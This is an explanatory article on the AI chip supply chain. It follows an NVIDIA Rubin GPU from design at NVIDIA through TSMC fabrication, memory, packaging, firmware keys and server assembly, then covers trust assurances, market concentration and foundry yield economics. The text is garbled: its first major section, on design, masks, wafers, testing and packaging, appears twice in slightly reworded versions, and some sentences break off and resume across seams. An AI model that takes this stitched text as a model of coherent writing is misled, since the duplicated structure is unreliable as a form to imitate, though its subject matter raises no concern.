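# The AI chip supply chain: TSMC, NVIDIA and trust in hardware

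## How an AI chip is designed, made and assembled

An AI chip is an integrated circuit specialised for training and running AI models. Two companies are central to the supply chain for the most advanced ones. NVIDIA, in California, is a *fabless designer*, meaning that it designs chips but owns no factory that makes them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is a *foundry*, meaning that it manufactures chips designed by its customers. It does most of this manufacturing in Taiwan. The chain also includes licensors, software firms, memory makers, packaging houses, server builders and resellers, most of which play some part in a chip before anyone switches it on.

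Governments and companies that rely on AI chips disagree about what should make one trustworthy. Some would base trust on the country where the chip is made, and some on restrictions on who may buy it. Others want a chip that only its owner can control, or evidence about the chip itself, regardless of who made it. All these positions depend on facts about production, such as who holds the design and who could alter something without the others noticing. The simplest way to learn those facts is to follow one chip from design to assembly.

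The chip described here is Rubin, the successor to NVIDIA's Blackwell. It is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of processor originally developed for computer graphics that does many calculations in parallel. In *Business*, the opening part of its latest annual filing, NVIDIA gave the second half of fiscal 2027 (roughly August 2026 to January 2027) as the period for the first production shipments.

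### Design

A chip like Rubin begins as a list of requirements. Engineers turn the list into a structure of logic blocks, then a detailed model of the circuit in code, and finally, with electronic design automation software, a drawing of physical shapes. This process takes a year or longer for leading AI chips, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. It also takes many people. About 31,000 of NVIDIA's 42,000 employees worked in research and development at the end of fiscal 2026, according to its *2026 Annual Report*.

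NVIDIA can license ready-made blocks of a chip's design, known as IP cores, instead of designing every block itself. One supplier is Arm, a British company that licenses processor designs. NVIDIA's older Grace processor has 72 of Arm's Neoverse cores. For Vera, the central processor that sits beside Rubin, NVIDIA designed its own cores, which run the same Arm software. But NVIDIA still uses 64 Neoverse cores in BlueField-4, the chip that runs networking, storage and security services in the same server. The buyer of a Rubin system therefore also relies on Arm's work in the component that keeps customers sharing the machine separate from one another. Arm doesn't need to see the rest of the chip, but NVIDIA has to satisfy itself about a block that it did not write.

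The design software comes from specialists such as Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens. NVIDIA's engineers checked Blackwell on Cadence's Palladium and Protium machines, which imitate a chip's behaviour before it is made. Designers also run simulations, scan the code for errors and prove mathematically that some parts of the logic are correct. The software firms usually see little of a customer's design, because customers run the tools themselves. But at each stage the tools translate the design into something far too large for a person to read, so designers mostly check one tool's output with another tool.

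Long before manufacturing begins, TSMC gives NVIDIA a process design kit, which contains the rules and data for designing a chip on a particular *process node*. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and its label, such as "3-nanometre", is not a measured size. NVIDIA's Blackwell uses TSMC's 4NP process and Rubin uses N3P, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*. A layout drawn to one foundry's rules will not work at another without extensive redesign, so choosing a node ties the chip to particular factories for years.

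The design stage ends with tape-out, when NVIDIA sends TSMC layout files that describe every shape on every layer of the chip. TSMC does not get the code or the reasoning behind the design. Its engineers could in principle work out the logic from the shapes, but this would be a huge job for a chip with 336 billion transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing). NVIDIA knows the rules of TSMC's process but not the full recipe, so each company lacks much of the information it would need to check the other's work.

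### Masks and wafers

TSMC next turns the layout into *masks*, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer and work like stencils for light. Light spreads at edges this small, so engineers use software to distort the mask's pattern in advance and cancel the error. NVIDIA names Siemens' Calibre among the tools for this correction. A mask compared with NVIDIA's drawing would therefore show mismatches everywhere, nearly all of them intended. Mask-making also has its own suppliers. TNW's *TSMC backs ASML's plan for bigger masks* mentions makers of blank plates, protective films, writing machines, and inspection and repair tools.

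The mask also limits the size of the chip. A lithography machine projects the mask's pattern at a quarter of its original size, so today's six-inch masks can print an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*, 2026). Engineers call this the reticle limit, "reticle" being another word for a mask. The biggest processors from NVIDIA and Google, at about 800 square millimetres, are already close to it.

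This is why Rubin has two compute *dies*. A die is a single piece of patterned silicon cut from a wafer. NVIDIA made each of Rubin's about as large as one exposure allows and connected them with a fast link inside the package. The size limit will not rise soon. The newest machines from ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced lithography equipment, print finer detail but expose only about half the area at once. TSMC plans to use these machines in volume production from 2030. Twelve-inch masks would let them print a full-sized die in one exposure, but TSMC (2026) and ASML do not expect such masks in advanced production before 2033.

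Once the masks are ready, the fab (fabrication plant) can start on wafers, which are discs of extremely pure silicon 300 millimetres across. Each wafer yields dozens of usable AI dies. The process takes hundreds of steps and repeats the same basic cycle layer by layer. Machines lay down a thin film of material, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical and expose it to the mask's pattern. They develop the coating, which opens gaps in it, and etch away the material exposed in the gaps. Then they strip the coating and begin the next layer. Along the way, they implant other elements to change how the silicon conducts, and polish the surface flat. The transistors come first, followed by layers of metal wiring and a protective cover with openings for the contacts.

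The fab uses extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, for the finest layers. Glass absorbs this light, so the mask for these layers is a patterned mirror rather than a transparent plate.

All of this happens inside TSMC's fab, almost entirely by machine. TSMC controls the masks, the recipe and the measuring instruments, and could change any of them, while NVIDIA sees what comes out. In its *2026 Annual Report*, NVIDIA warns investors that it lacks direct control over quantity, quality and delivery, and that suppliers may change their products "without our qualification", meaning before NVIDIA has tested and approved the change. The warning is presumably about commercial changes, such as a substitute material or an adjusted step that lowers quality. But it shows that the designer does not automatically learn of every change, which matters just as much if the concern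 is deliberate tampering.

### Testing and packaging

Test equipment checks each die with fine probes, a saw cuts the wafer apart, and only the good dies go on to packaging. The packaged chips then go through a second round of tests, including burn-in, which runs them at extreme temperatures and voltages so that weak parts fail in the factory rather than after delivery. Engineers choose these tests to catch manufacturing defects, so a pass is good evidence that the chip does what it should but gives little evidence about anything else it might do.

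*Packaging* used to mean putting a die in a protective case with electrical contacts. For an AI chip, it now resembles a second round of chipmaking. TSMC's main method, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), places processor dies and memory side by side on a shared base full of fine wiring, so they work as one chip. The memory is *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), a stack of dies connected vertically through the silicon. It sits beside the processor and can supply it with data far faster than ordinary memory modules elsewhere on the board.

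Rubin has up to 288 gigabytes of HBM in stacks 12 dies high. 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* lists eight stacks, which means up to 36 gigabytes per stack and 96 memory dies around two compute dies. According to Notebookcheck, the shared base covers about four times the area of a single exposure, compared with 3.3 times for Blackwell. TSMC already makes larger bases. Chang and Chao (2026), in *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*, reported a version covering 5.5 exposures with a yield (the share that works) above 98 per cent. Yield needs to be high because a failed package can waste good dies and expensive memory.

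This stage involves more companies. NVIDIA buys memory from SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and from Micron of the United States. Each stack arrives as a finished component with a layer of control logic at its base, and nearly all the data Rubin processes passes through it. Another company may do the packaging. A Reuters report from late 2026, carried by The Standard, cited one unnamed executive as saying that NVIDIA is putting billions of dollars into CoWoS capacity at Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL), a unit of Taiwan's ASE Technology. NVIDIA did not comment. An outside packager receives tested dies and memory stacks. It does not need the layout files, but it could swap or add a part.

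Packaging can also take place far from the fab. When TSMC made its first Blackwell wafer in Arizona in late 2025, the chips still had to go to Taiwan to be finished, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S*.

Making an AI chip on the most advanced nodes takes perhaps five to seven months from blank wafer to finished chip, though this is a very rough estimate. A common rough figure for time in the fab is three to four months. *Methodology*, which explains a model of chip output by the research group Epoch AI, then allows one to four weeks for testing and cutting the wafer and about eight more weeks for CoWoS, assembly and final test.

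## How an AI chip is designed, made and assembled

An AI chip is an integrated circuit specialised for training and running AI models. Two companies are central to the supply chain for the most advanced ones. NVIDIA, in California, is a *fabless designer*, meaning that it designs chips but owns no factory that makes them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is a *foundry*, meaning that it manufactures chips designed by its customers, and it does so mostly in Taiwan. The chain also includes licensors, software firms, memory makers, packaging houses, server builders and resellers, most of which are involved with a chip before anyone switches it on.

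Governments and companies that rely on AI chips disagree about what should make one trustworthy. Some would base trust on the country where the chip is made, and some on control over who may buy it. Others want a chip that only its owner can control, or evidence about the chip itself, whoever made it. All these positions depend on facts about production, such as who holds the design and who could alter something without the others noticing. Following one chip through production is the simplest way to learn those facts.

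The chip described here is Rubin, the successor to NVIDIA's Blackwell. It is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of processor that was first used for computer graphics and does many calculations in parallel. In *Business*, the opening part of its latest annual filing, NVIDIA said production shipments would begin in the second half of fiscal 2027, roughly August 2026 to January 2027.

### Design

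Engineers design a chip like Rubin by turning a list of requirements into a structure of logic blocks, then into a detailed model of the circuit written as code. They then use electronic design automation software to turn that model into a drawing of physical shapes. The process takes a year or longer for leading AI chips, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. It also takes many people. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) states that about 31,000 of the company's 42,000 employees worked in research and development at the end of fiscal 2026.

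A chip designer such as NVIDIA can license ready-made components, known as IP cores, instead of designing every block itself. Arm, a British company, licenses processor designs in this way. NVIDIA's older Grace processor has 72 of Arm's Neoverse cores. NVIDIA designed its own cores for Vera, the central processor that sits beside Rubin, though they run the same Arm software. But it still uses 64 Neoverse cores in BlueField-4, the chip that runs networking, storage and security services in the same server. So the buyer of a Rubin system also relies on Arm's work, in the component that keeps the machine's tenants apart. NVIDIA has to satisfy itself that Arm's block is trustworthy, while Arm doesn't need to see the rest of the chip.

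Chip designers use software from specialists such as Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens. Engineers at NVIDIA checked Blackwell on Cadence's Palladium and Protium machines, which imitate a chip's behaviour before the chip exists. Designers also run simulations, scan the code for errors and prove mathematically that some parts of the logic are correct. Customers run the tools themselves, so the software firms usually see little of their designs. But at each stage the tools translate the design into a form far too large for a person to read, so designers mostly check one tool's output with another tool.

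Long before manufacturing begins, TSMC gives NVIDIA a process design kit, which contains the rules and data for designing chips on one *process node*, or generation of manufacturing technology. A node's label, such as "3-nanometre", does not refer to a measured size. Blackwell uses TSMC's 4NP process and Rubin uses its N3P, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*. A layout drawn to one foundry's rules will not work at another without extensive redesign, so NVIDIA's choice of node ties the chip to particular factories.

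The design stage ends with tape-out, when NVIDIA sends TSMC layout files that describe every shape on every layer of the chip, but not the code or reasoning behind the design. TSMC's engineers could in principle work out the logic from the shapes, but with 336 billion transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) this would be a huge job. NVIDIA knows the rules of TSMC's process but not the full recipe, so each company has only about half of the information it would need to check the other's work.

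### Masks and wafers

TSMC next turns the layout into *masks*. A mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer and works like a stencil for light. Light spreads at edges this small, so engineers use software to distort the mask's pattern in advance, which cancels the error and gives the silicon the intended shapes. A mask therefore differs from NVIDIA's drawing throughout, and nearly all the differences are intended. NVIDIA names Siemens' Calibre among the tools for this correction. Mask-making has its own suppliers. TNW's *TSMC backs ASML’s plan for bigger masks* mentions makers of blank plates, protective films, writing machines, and inspection and repair tools.

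The mask also limits the size of the chip. A lithography machine shrinks the mask's pattern to a quarter of its size, and today's six-inch masks leave room for a printed area of 26 by 33 millimetres. That is 858 square millimetres, the figure given in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (2026). Engineers call this the reticle limit, because a mask is also called a reticle. The biggest processors from NVIDIA and Google are already close to it, at about 800 square millimetres.

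This is why Rubin has two compute *dies*. A die is a single piece of patterned silicon cut from a wafer. NVIDIA made each of Rubin's dies about as large as one exposure allows, then connected them with a fast link inside the package. The size limit will not rise soon. The newest machines from ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced lithography equipment, print finer detail but expose only about half the area at once. TSMC plans to use them in volume from 2030. Twelve-inch masks would let these machines print a full-sized die in one exposure, but TSMC (2026) and ASML do not expect such masks in advanced production before 2033.

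Once the masks are ready, the fabrication plant, or fab, can start on wafers, which are discs of extremely pure silicon 300 millimetres across. One wafer gives dozens of usable AI dies. Machines build the dies up in layers. For each layer, they lay down a thin film of material, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical and expose the coating to the mask's pattern. They then develop the coating to open gaps in it, etch away the material under the gaps and strip off the coating. At some stages they also polish the surface flat or implant other elements to change how the silicon conducts. The transistors come first, followed by layers of metal wiring and a protective cover with openings for the contacts. The whole process takes hundreds of steps.

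The fab prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Glass absorbs this light, so the masks for these layers are patterned mirrors rather than transparent plates.

All of this happens inside TSMC's fab, almost entirely by machine. TSMC controls the masks, the recipe and the instruments that measure the result, and could change any of them, while NVIDIA sees what comes out. In its *2026 Annual Report*, NVIDIA warns investors that it lacks direct control over quantity, quality and delivery, and that suppliers may change their products "without our qualification", meaning before NVIDIA has tested and approved the change. The concern is presumably commercial, such as a substitute material or an adjusted step that lowers quality. But the warning also shows that the designer does not automatically learn of every change, which matters just as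 much to someone worried about deliberate changes.

### Testing and packaging

Test equipment checks each die with fine probes, a saw cuts up the wafer, and only the good dies are packaged. The packaged chips are then tested again, including a burn-in at extreme temperatures and voltages that makes weak parts fail before they reach the customer. Engineers choose these tests to catch manufacturing defects, so passing them is good evidence that a chip does what it should, but only weak evidence about whether it does anything else.

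*Packaging* used to mean putting a die in a protective case with electrical contacts. For an AI chip, it now resembles a second round of chipmaking. TSMC's main method, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), places processor dies and memory next to one another on a shared base with fine wiring, so that they work as one chip. The memory is *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), a stack of memory dies with vertical connections through the silicon. It can supply data to the processor far faster than ordinary memory modules elsewhere on the board.

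Rubin has up to 288 gigabytes of HBM in stacks 12 dies high. 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* lists eight stacks, which means 36 gigabytes per stack and 96 memory dies around two compute dies. The shared base covers about four times the area of a single exposure, compared with 3.3 times for Blackwell, according to Notebookcheck. TSMC already makes larger bases. Chang and Chao (2026), in *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*, reported one with the area of 5.5 exposures and a yield (the share that work) above 98 per cent. Yield needs to be high because a failed package can waste good dies and expensive memory.

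This stage involves more companies. NVIDIA buys memory from SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and from Micron of the United States. Each memory stack arrives as a finished component with a layer of control logic at its base, and nearly all the data Rubin processes passes through these layers. Another company may do the packaging. A Reuters report from late 2026, carried by The Standard, said that NVIDIA is providing billions of dollars to expand CoWoS capacity at Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL), a unit of Taiwan's ASE Technology. The source was one unnamed executive, and NVIDIA did not comment. An outside packager receives dies and memory stacks and does not need the full layout files, but it could swap or add a part.

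Packaging can also take place far from the fab. TSMC made the first U.S. Blackwell wafer in Arizona in late 2025, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan to be finished, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S.*

An advanced AI chip takes roughly five to seven months to go from blank wafer to finished chip. A common rough figure for time in the fab is three to four months at the most advanced nodes. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains the research group's model of chip output, allows another one to four weeks for testing and cutting the wafer, then about eight more for CoWoS, assembly and final test. The total is a loose estimate. The same model assumes the wafer is completed about 10 weeks before shipment, while a companion analysis by Epoch AI places the making of the dies 16 weeks before. A customer placing a new order may wait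 even longer, since NVIDIA has at times faced lead times of more than 12 months from its own suppliers.

### Firmware, keys and servers

A packaged chip needs *firmware*, the low-level software that starts it up and manages its basic functions. It also needs a secret key, a long random number unique to that chip. Manufacturers commonly write this key into microscopic fuses, which nobody can reset. The key and the circuits that protect it form the chip's root of trust, on which its other security checks depend. One is secure boot, in which the chip runs only firmware that has a valid digital signature from its maker. Another is attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about its identity and the firmware it is running. NVIDIA lists both among the features of ConnectX-9, the network chip in Rubin servers.

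A company that controls a chip's keys has power over the chip without any access to the silicon. Someone at the station that installs the secret keys might copy them, which would let another device pass for the genuine chip. The firmware signing key matters even more, because its holder can change how every chip of that model behaves, years after the sale, through an update that owners install. NVIDIA needs this ability to repair security flaws, so buyers who want the repairs have to accept that NVIDIA has it.

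Other companies build the machine around the chip. NVIDIA tells investors, "We do not assemble, test, or package our products," and names Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that do. Two Rubin GPUs and one Vera processor make up what NVIDIA calls a superchip. Each tray holds two superchips, and the trays slide into a cabinet, the Vera Rubin NVL72. The cabinet holds 72 GPUs, which contain 144 compute dies and 576 stacks of memory (eight per GPU). The builders cannot see inside a die, but they handle nearly everything around it, including the power supply, the network parts and the small controller that lets an administrator restart the machine remotely.

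NVIDIA sells its GPUs in whole racks, in subsystems or as single modules. Its direct customers include server makers, integrators and distributors, so the first buyer is often not the user, and a GPU may be sold more than once before it reaches a data centre. In its annual report, NVIDIA acknowledges an unauthorised "gray market" in its products, but discusses it mainly as a problem for forecasting demand.

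### Who can see or change what

The table shows what each party's place in the chain allows it to do. The last column covers only access, not how easily someone could hide a change. It does not imply that any of these companies has misused its position.

| Party | Receives | Can see | Could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer (NVIDIA) | Licensed blocks, design software, the foundry's design kit | The design, apart from the inner workings of some licensed blocks; test results | The design, and the firmware even after sale |
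| Block licensor (Arm) | The customer's requirements | Its own block | Its own block |
| Design software firm (Cadence, Synopsys, Siemens) | Fault reports, sometimes with pieces of a design | Little of the design, as a rule | What the tools produce |
| Foundry and mask-maker (TSMC) | Layout files | Every shape on every layer, without the code behind it | Masks, process steps, wafers |
| Memory maker (SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron) | Specifications for the stack | Its own stack | The stack and its control logic |
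| Packager (TSMC, SPIL) | Dies, memory stacks, bases | The parts and how they connect | Which parts go in |
| Test and key-installation site | Test programs, firmware, perhaps keys | Test results, serial numbers, perhaps keys | Which chips pass, and what firmware and keys they get |
| Server builder (Hon Hai, Wistron) | Packaged chips, board designs | The boards and their firmware | Boards, added components, board firmware |
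| Distributor or integrator | Finished products | Serial numbers, the next buyer | Where the product goes |
| Data-centre operator | A working system | Its settings and, unless the hardware hides it, the data | Settings, firmware version, location |

The table has no row for the user, who may only rent time on the operator's machines. A user who rents has no access to the chip and must rely on what the hardware and the operator report.

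### Four assurances

"Can this chip be trusted?" covers at least four questions, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

*Supply* means that the buyer can rely on continuing to get as many chips as they need, when they need them. *Integrity* means that the chip matches its design, with nothing added, altered or left out. *Secrecy* means that the chip does not leak what it processes, such as a company's AI model or a hospital's records. *Custody* means that the chip is where it should be, held by someone entitled to have it.

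Integrity does not guarantee the other assurances, such as secrecy. If NVIDIA's engineers leave a weakness in the circuits that keep one customer's data from another, TSMC will reproduce it on every die, so a chip with perfect integrity can still expose data. Rubin supports confidential computing, hardware features that keep data and programs hidden even from the operator of the machine, but these protect a customer only if the design is sound and the keys have stayed secret. Conversely, someone could alter a chip so that it fails early or gives wrong answers without ever leaking data.

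Custody is also independent of whether a chip is genuine or unaltered. A smuggled GPU can be genuine, and a GPU in the right locked data hall, with perfect paperwork, may have arrived with altered firmware. People disagree about what custody should cover, because it depends on where a chip "should" be. A buyer mainly wants to know that nobody has stolen or swapped its hardware, while an exporting government wants to know that the buyer has not passed it on.

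Unlike the other three, supply can't be verified by examining a chip, because even a flawless, secure chip doesn't guarantee that the buyer can get more. Supply depends on contracts, spare capacity, stocks and what happens to a few factories. Buyers would have some warning of a shortage because chips take time to finish. If the fabs stopped tomorrow, packaging lines could keep working through finished wafers for a while, and the last chips would come out two or three months later, by Epoch AI's timings.

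Strengthening one assurance can weaken another. NVIDIA has added suppliers to make its production more resilient, but each new supplier is another company that could see or change something. A location check strengthens custody, but it works by revealing information about the chip, which an owner who cares about secrecy may not want. A second foundry is probably the most direct protection for supply, but using one would mean giving another company a full set of layout files.

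## How few firms the chain depends on, and why

A buyer seeking a second foundry for a chip like Rubin would have very few choices. Three companies supply most of the memory, and only one sells the most advanced lithography machines. Each firm's reported market share depends a lot on what the analyst counted, so every figure needs a date and a measure.

### Measured shares

TSMC took 72.5 per cent of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9 per cent and SMIC, China's largest foundry, third with 5.4 per cent. TSMC's lead has been widening. Its share was 64.4 per cent in 2024 and 69.9 per cent in 2025, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). These shares cover every kind of chip that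 foundries make for customers, including cheap power controllers, but not the chips that a company such as Intel makes for itself.

AI chips need the *leading edge*, the newest few nodes, where TSMC's share is higher. People often put that share at about 90 per cent. The number seems to come from a 2021 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group, which put Taiwan's 2019 share of capacity below 10 nanometres at 92 per cent. That figure is old, and it measures manufacturing capacity in Taiwan rather than TSMC's sales.

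Newer figures suggest that TSMC earns more than 80 per cent of all foundry revenue at 7 nanometres and below, and probably well above that. Market Business News reported that these nodes brought in 79 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If the proportion was roughly the same a quarter earlier, TSMC's share would have exceeded 80 per cent even if Samsung's foundry and SMIC had earned all their revenue from such nodes, which they certainly did not.

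High-performance computing supplied 68 per cent of TSMC's revenue of $46.7 billion in that third quarter. The category includes ordinary server processors as well as AI chips, so the 68 per cent figure overstates AI's share of TSMC's business.

NVIDIA's position is harder to measure, because chip designers rarely disclose how many units they sell. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that NVIDIA's chips provided over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of NVIDIA's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit ignores memory and software, so two chips with the same score may do quite different amounts of useful work.

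Epoch AI estimates NVIDIA's chip shipments by taking the company's quarterly computing revenue, splitting it between chip models using management's comments, and dividing by estimated prices. Most of the resulting 90 per cent intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central estimate. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company shipped four million Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100) and three million Blackwells outside China up to October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is reasonably close. The estimates for other designers are weaker, and Amazon's are the weakest. Errors of this size would not change NVIDIA's first place, because it shipped about three times as much computing power as Google, its nearest rival, in the last quarter of 2025.

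NVIDIA's three HBM suppliers also make nearly all the HBM for other designers' AI chips. The precise shares analysts publish are usually for DRAM, the broader type of memory that includes HBM. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) gives Samsung 38 per cent of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix 29, Micron 21 and China's CXMT 9. In HBM, however, SK Hynix had the largest share in the second quarter, according to an analyst in Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026), although the analyst expects Samsung to overtake it in 2027.

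HBM also competes with ordinary memory for the same makers' capacity. ITHome's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026) reported that HBM revenue nearly doubled in the third quarter but shrank as a share of DRAM revenue, because sales of ordinary memory grew even faster. Most of the big new memory factories will not start production until 2028.

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Nikon and Canon of Japan sell only older types. ASML's monopoly does little to explain TSMC's lead over Samsung and Intel, which buy the same machines. At TSMC's October 2026 results call, an analyst asked whether the company's plan to wait for ASML's newest model was putting it behind. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, replied that adopting it later was no disadvantage, according to the transcript that 张 (2026) published in *台积电法说会*.

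### Why TSMC stays ahead

Much of the answer lies in the yield of TSMC's dies. The simplest model assumes that fatal defects land on a wafer at random, like raindrops on paving stones. If a die has area A and the wafer has D defects per unit of area, the average die has A × D defects. The chance that a die has none is

Y = e^(−AD)

where e is about 2.718. The area is in the exponent, so a large die suffers far more than a small one from the same defects. The table applies the formula to a small die of the size used in phones, to the largest die that one exposure can print, and to an imaginary die twice as large. The defect rates are illustrative, as foundries keep their real ones secret.

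| Die area | Yield at 0.1 defects per square cm | Yield at 0.3 defects per square cm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 square mm | 90% | 74% |
| 858 square mm | 42% | 8% |
| 1,716 square mm | 18% | 0.6% |

A foundry with the higher defect rate could still run a decent business in phone chips, but it would be in serious trouble with the largest AI dies. A wafer has room for about 60 of these dies. The foundry with the lower defect rate would get about 25 good ones per wafer and the other about five, though both would spend about the same on each wafer. The last row also shows why it helps NVIDIA to build Rubin from two dies. The factory tests each die before packaging, so if one is defective, the other can still be used.

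Real yields are usually better than this because defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched, and because designers include spare circuits. The full H100 die, for example, has 144 processing blocks, but the main version of the product uses only 132, so NVIDIA can sell many dies that have a fault in one block. Larger dies still have lower yields, but the difference is smaller than it would otherwise be.

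Buying the machines does not give a foundry a low defect rate. Its engineers have to find out which of hundreds of steps causes each kind of defect by running wafers and examining the failures. The company that runs the most wafers therefore learns fastest, and a lower defect rate brings it more orders. Phone chips help to start this cycle because they are small enough to be profitable while a new process still has many defects. Apple's first phones with 3-nanometre chips went on sale roughly three years before NVIDIA was due to ship Rubin on a later version of that process. Phone makers had paid for much of the learning before NVIDIA's large dies arrived.

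Factories are also expensive, and most of the cost comes before the first sale. TSMC expects capital spending of $60–64 billion in 2026, about five times the 2025 revenue of Samsung's foundry business. TSMC can afford this because its operations generated about twice as much cash in the third quarter as it spent on new plant and equipment. A challenger would have to build without knowing whether customers would come, while TSMC builds for customers it already has. According to 张's transcript, TSMC plans capacity with its customers and their customers, and has sent staff to check the progress of data centres in the United States.

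Another reason customers prefer TSMC is that it does not sell chips of its own, a policy it has kept since its founding in 1987. Samsung designs phone processors and Intel sells server processors, so some of their potential foundry customers are also their competitors. These customers would have to show a rival their layouts before launch and trust it to treat them fairly when capacity is short. TSMC's policy isn't decisive by itself, since NVIDIA had Samsung make most of its 2020 generation of gaming chips, presumably because the price and capacity were right.

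TSMC's main weakness at the moment is that it cannot make enough chips to meet demand. TrendForce found that TSMC's 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre lines were fully booked in the second quarter of 2026. The customers TSMC cannot serve could give a second foundry the business it needs. TSMC normally stops adding capacity for a node once it reaches its target, but it is now adding 3-nanometre factories in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. Wei told analysts that TSMC did not intend to leave business for others.

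### Why buyers stay with NVIDIA

NVIDIA's rivals can hire the same foundry, so its lead depends on its software, the links between its chips and its early orders for scarce parts.

The software is CUDA, a set of programming tools and ready-made routines that NVIDIA has been building since 2006. Most AI researchers never write CUDA code. They use a framework such as PyTorch, which passes the heavy calculations to routines that engineers have tuned for NVIDIA's chips over many years. The same program may run on another chip, but often slowly or with errors until someone finds and rewrites the parts that cause trouble. An unnamed expert quoted by Third Bridge, a research firm, called software the biggest challenge for Google's chips, because most knowledge of Google's own tools stays inside the company.

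Habit strengthens this advantage, because people who learn on NVIDIA's chips go on to write code for them. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted 9,823 mentions of the H100 and H200 in research papers, more than double the year before. The most-cited chip from a start-up, Groq's, had 264. These counts probably overstate NVIDIA's dominance of the market, because the largest AI companies buy a great many chips and can afford engineers to adapt their software to other hardware. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs its models on chips from both Amazon and Google.

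Networking matters because the biggest models don't fit on one chip. Thousands of GPUs have to exchange results constantly, and a GPU that is waiting for data does no work. NVIDIA's NVLink connections let the 72 GPUs in a cabinet work almost as a single machine, and NVIDIA also sells the switches and cables that join cabinets together. Networking brought in about $20 billion of its $131 billion in data-centre revenue in the nine months to October 2025, according to figures compiled by Epoch AI. A competitor therefore has to match a whole system, and Google is the clearest example of a company that has built its own.

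NVIDIA also places orders that it can't cancel and pays deposits to secure wafers, memory and packaging before it has sold the finished chips. Its reported funding of packaging lines at SPIL fits this pattern. A smaller designer with an equally good chip could find that most of next year's capacity is already taken. Demand may fall while NVIDIA is still committed to buying the parts, and few rivals could survive a mistake of that size.

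NVIDIA's prices give some idea of how much these advantages are worth. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, one of the Blackwell chips, costs about $6,400 to produce. Huang said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. The difference also has to pay for research and software, but such a large markup gives every large customer a strong incentive to look for alternatives.

### Other designers, same foundry

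The big cloud companies are the customers with the most to gain. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and several of them now design their own chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites an estimate that Amazon's Trainium2 chip costs the company about $4,000. It has about two thirds of the computing power of an H100, which sells for over $20,000.

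The next table shows how much computing power each of the five largest designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. The figures come from Voronoi's *Ranked: The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*.

| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share of the five | Who makes the processor dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 2,960,000 | 66% | TSMC |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% | TSMC, mostly through Broadcom |
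| AMD | 226,000 | 5% | TSMC |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% | TSMC |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% | SMIC, plus earlier supplies from TSMC |

If NVIDIA raised its prices or shipped a flawed design, buyers could choose from the next three rows. But TSMC made the processors in all of the first four, which together account for 97 per cent of the total. The smaller programmes would not change this much, because TSMC also makes the custom chips of Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Most of these chips also need HBM from the same three companies. If TSMC's factories stopped, production of nearly all the alternatives would stop along with NVIDIA's.

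Custom chips add another intermediary to the chain. Google designs the overall structure of its tensor processing units (TPUs), while Broadcom, an American chip company, turns that design into a physical layout and places the orders with TSMC. Broadcom has also begun shipping OpenAI's first chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Google's and OpenAI's alternatives to NVIDIA therefore both depend on Broadcom as well as TSMC.

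Google is growing quickly, but it isn't clear that NVIDIA is losing market share. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to two million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The computing power that all designers sell in a quarter has been doubling about every nine months. Extrapolating that trend puts total third-quarter sales at about nine million H100-equivalents, in which case Google's share was still a little over a fifth.

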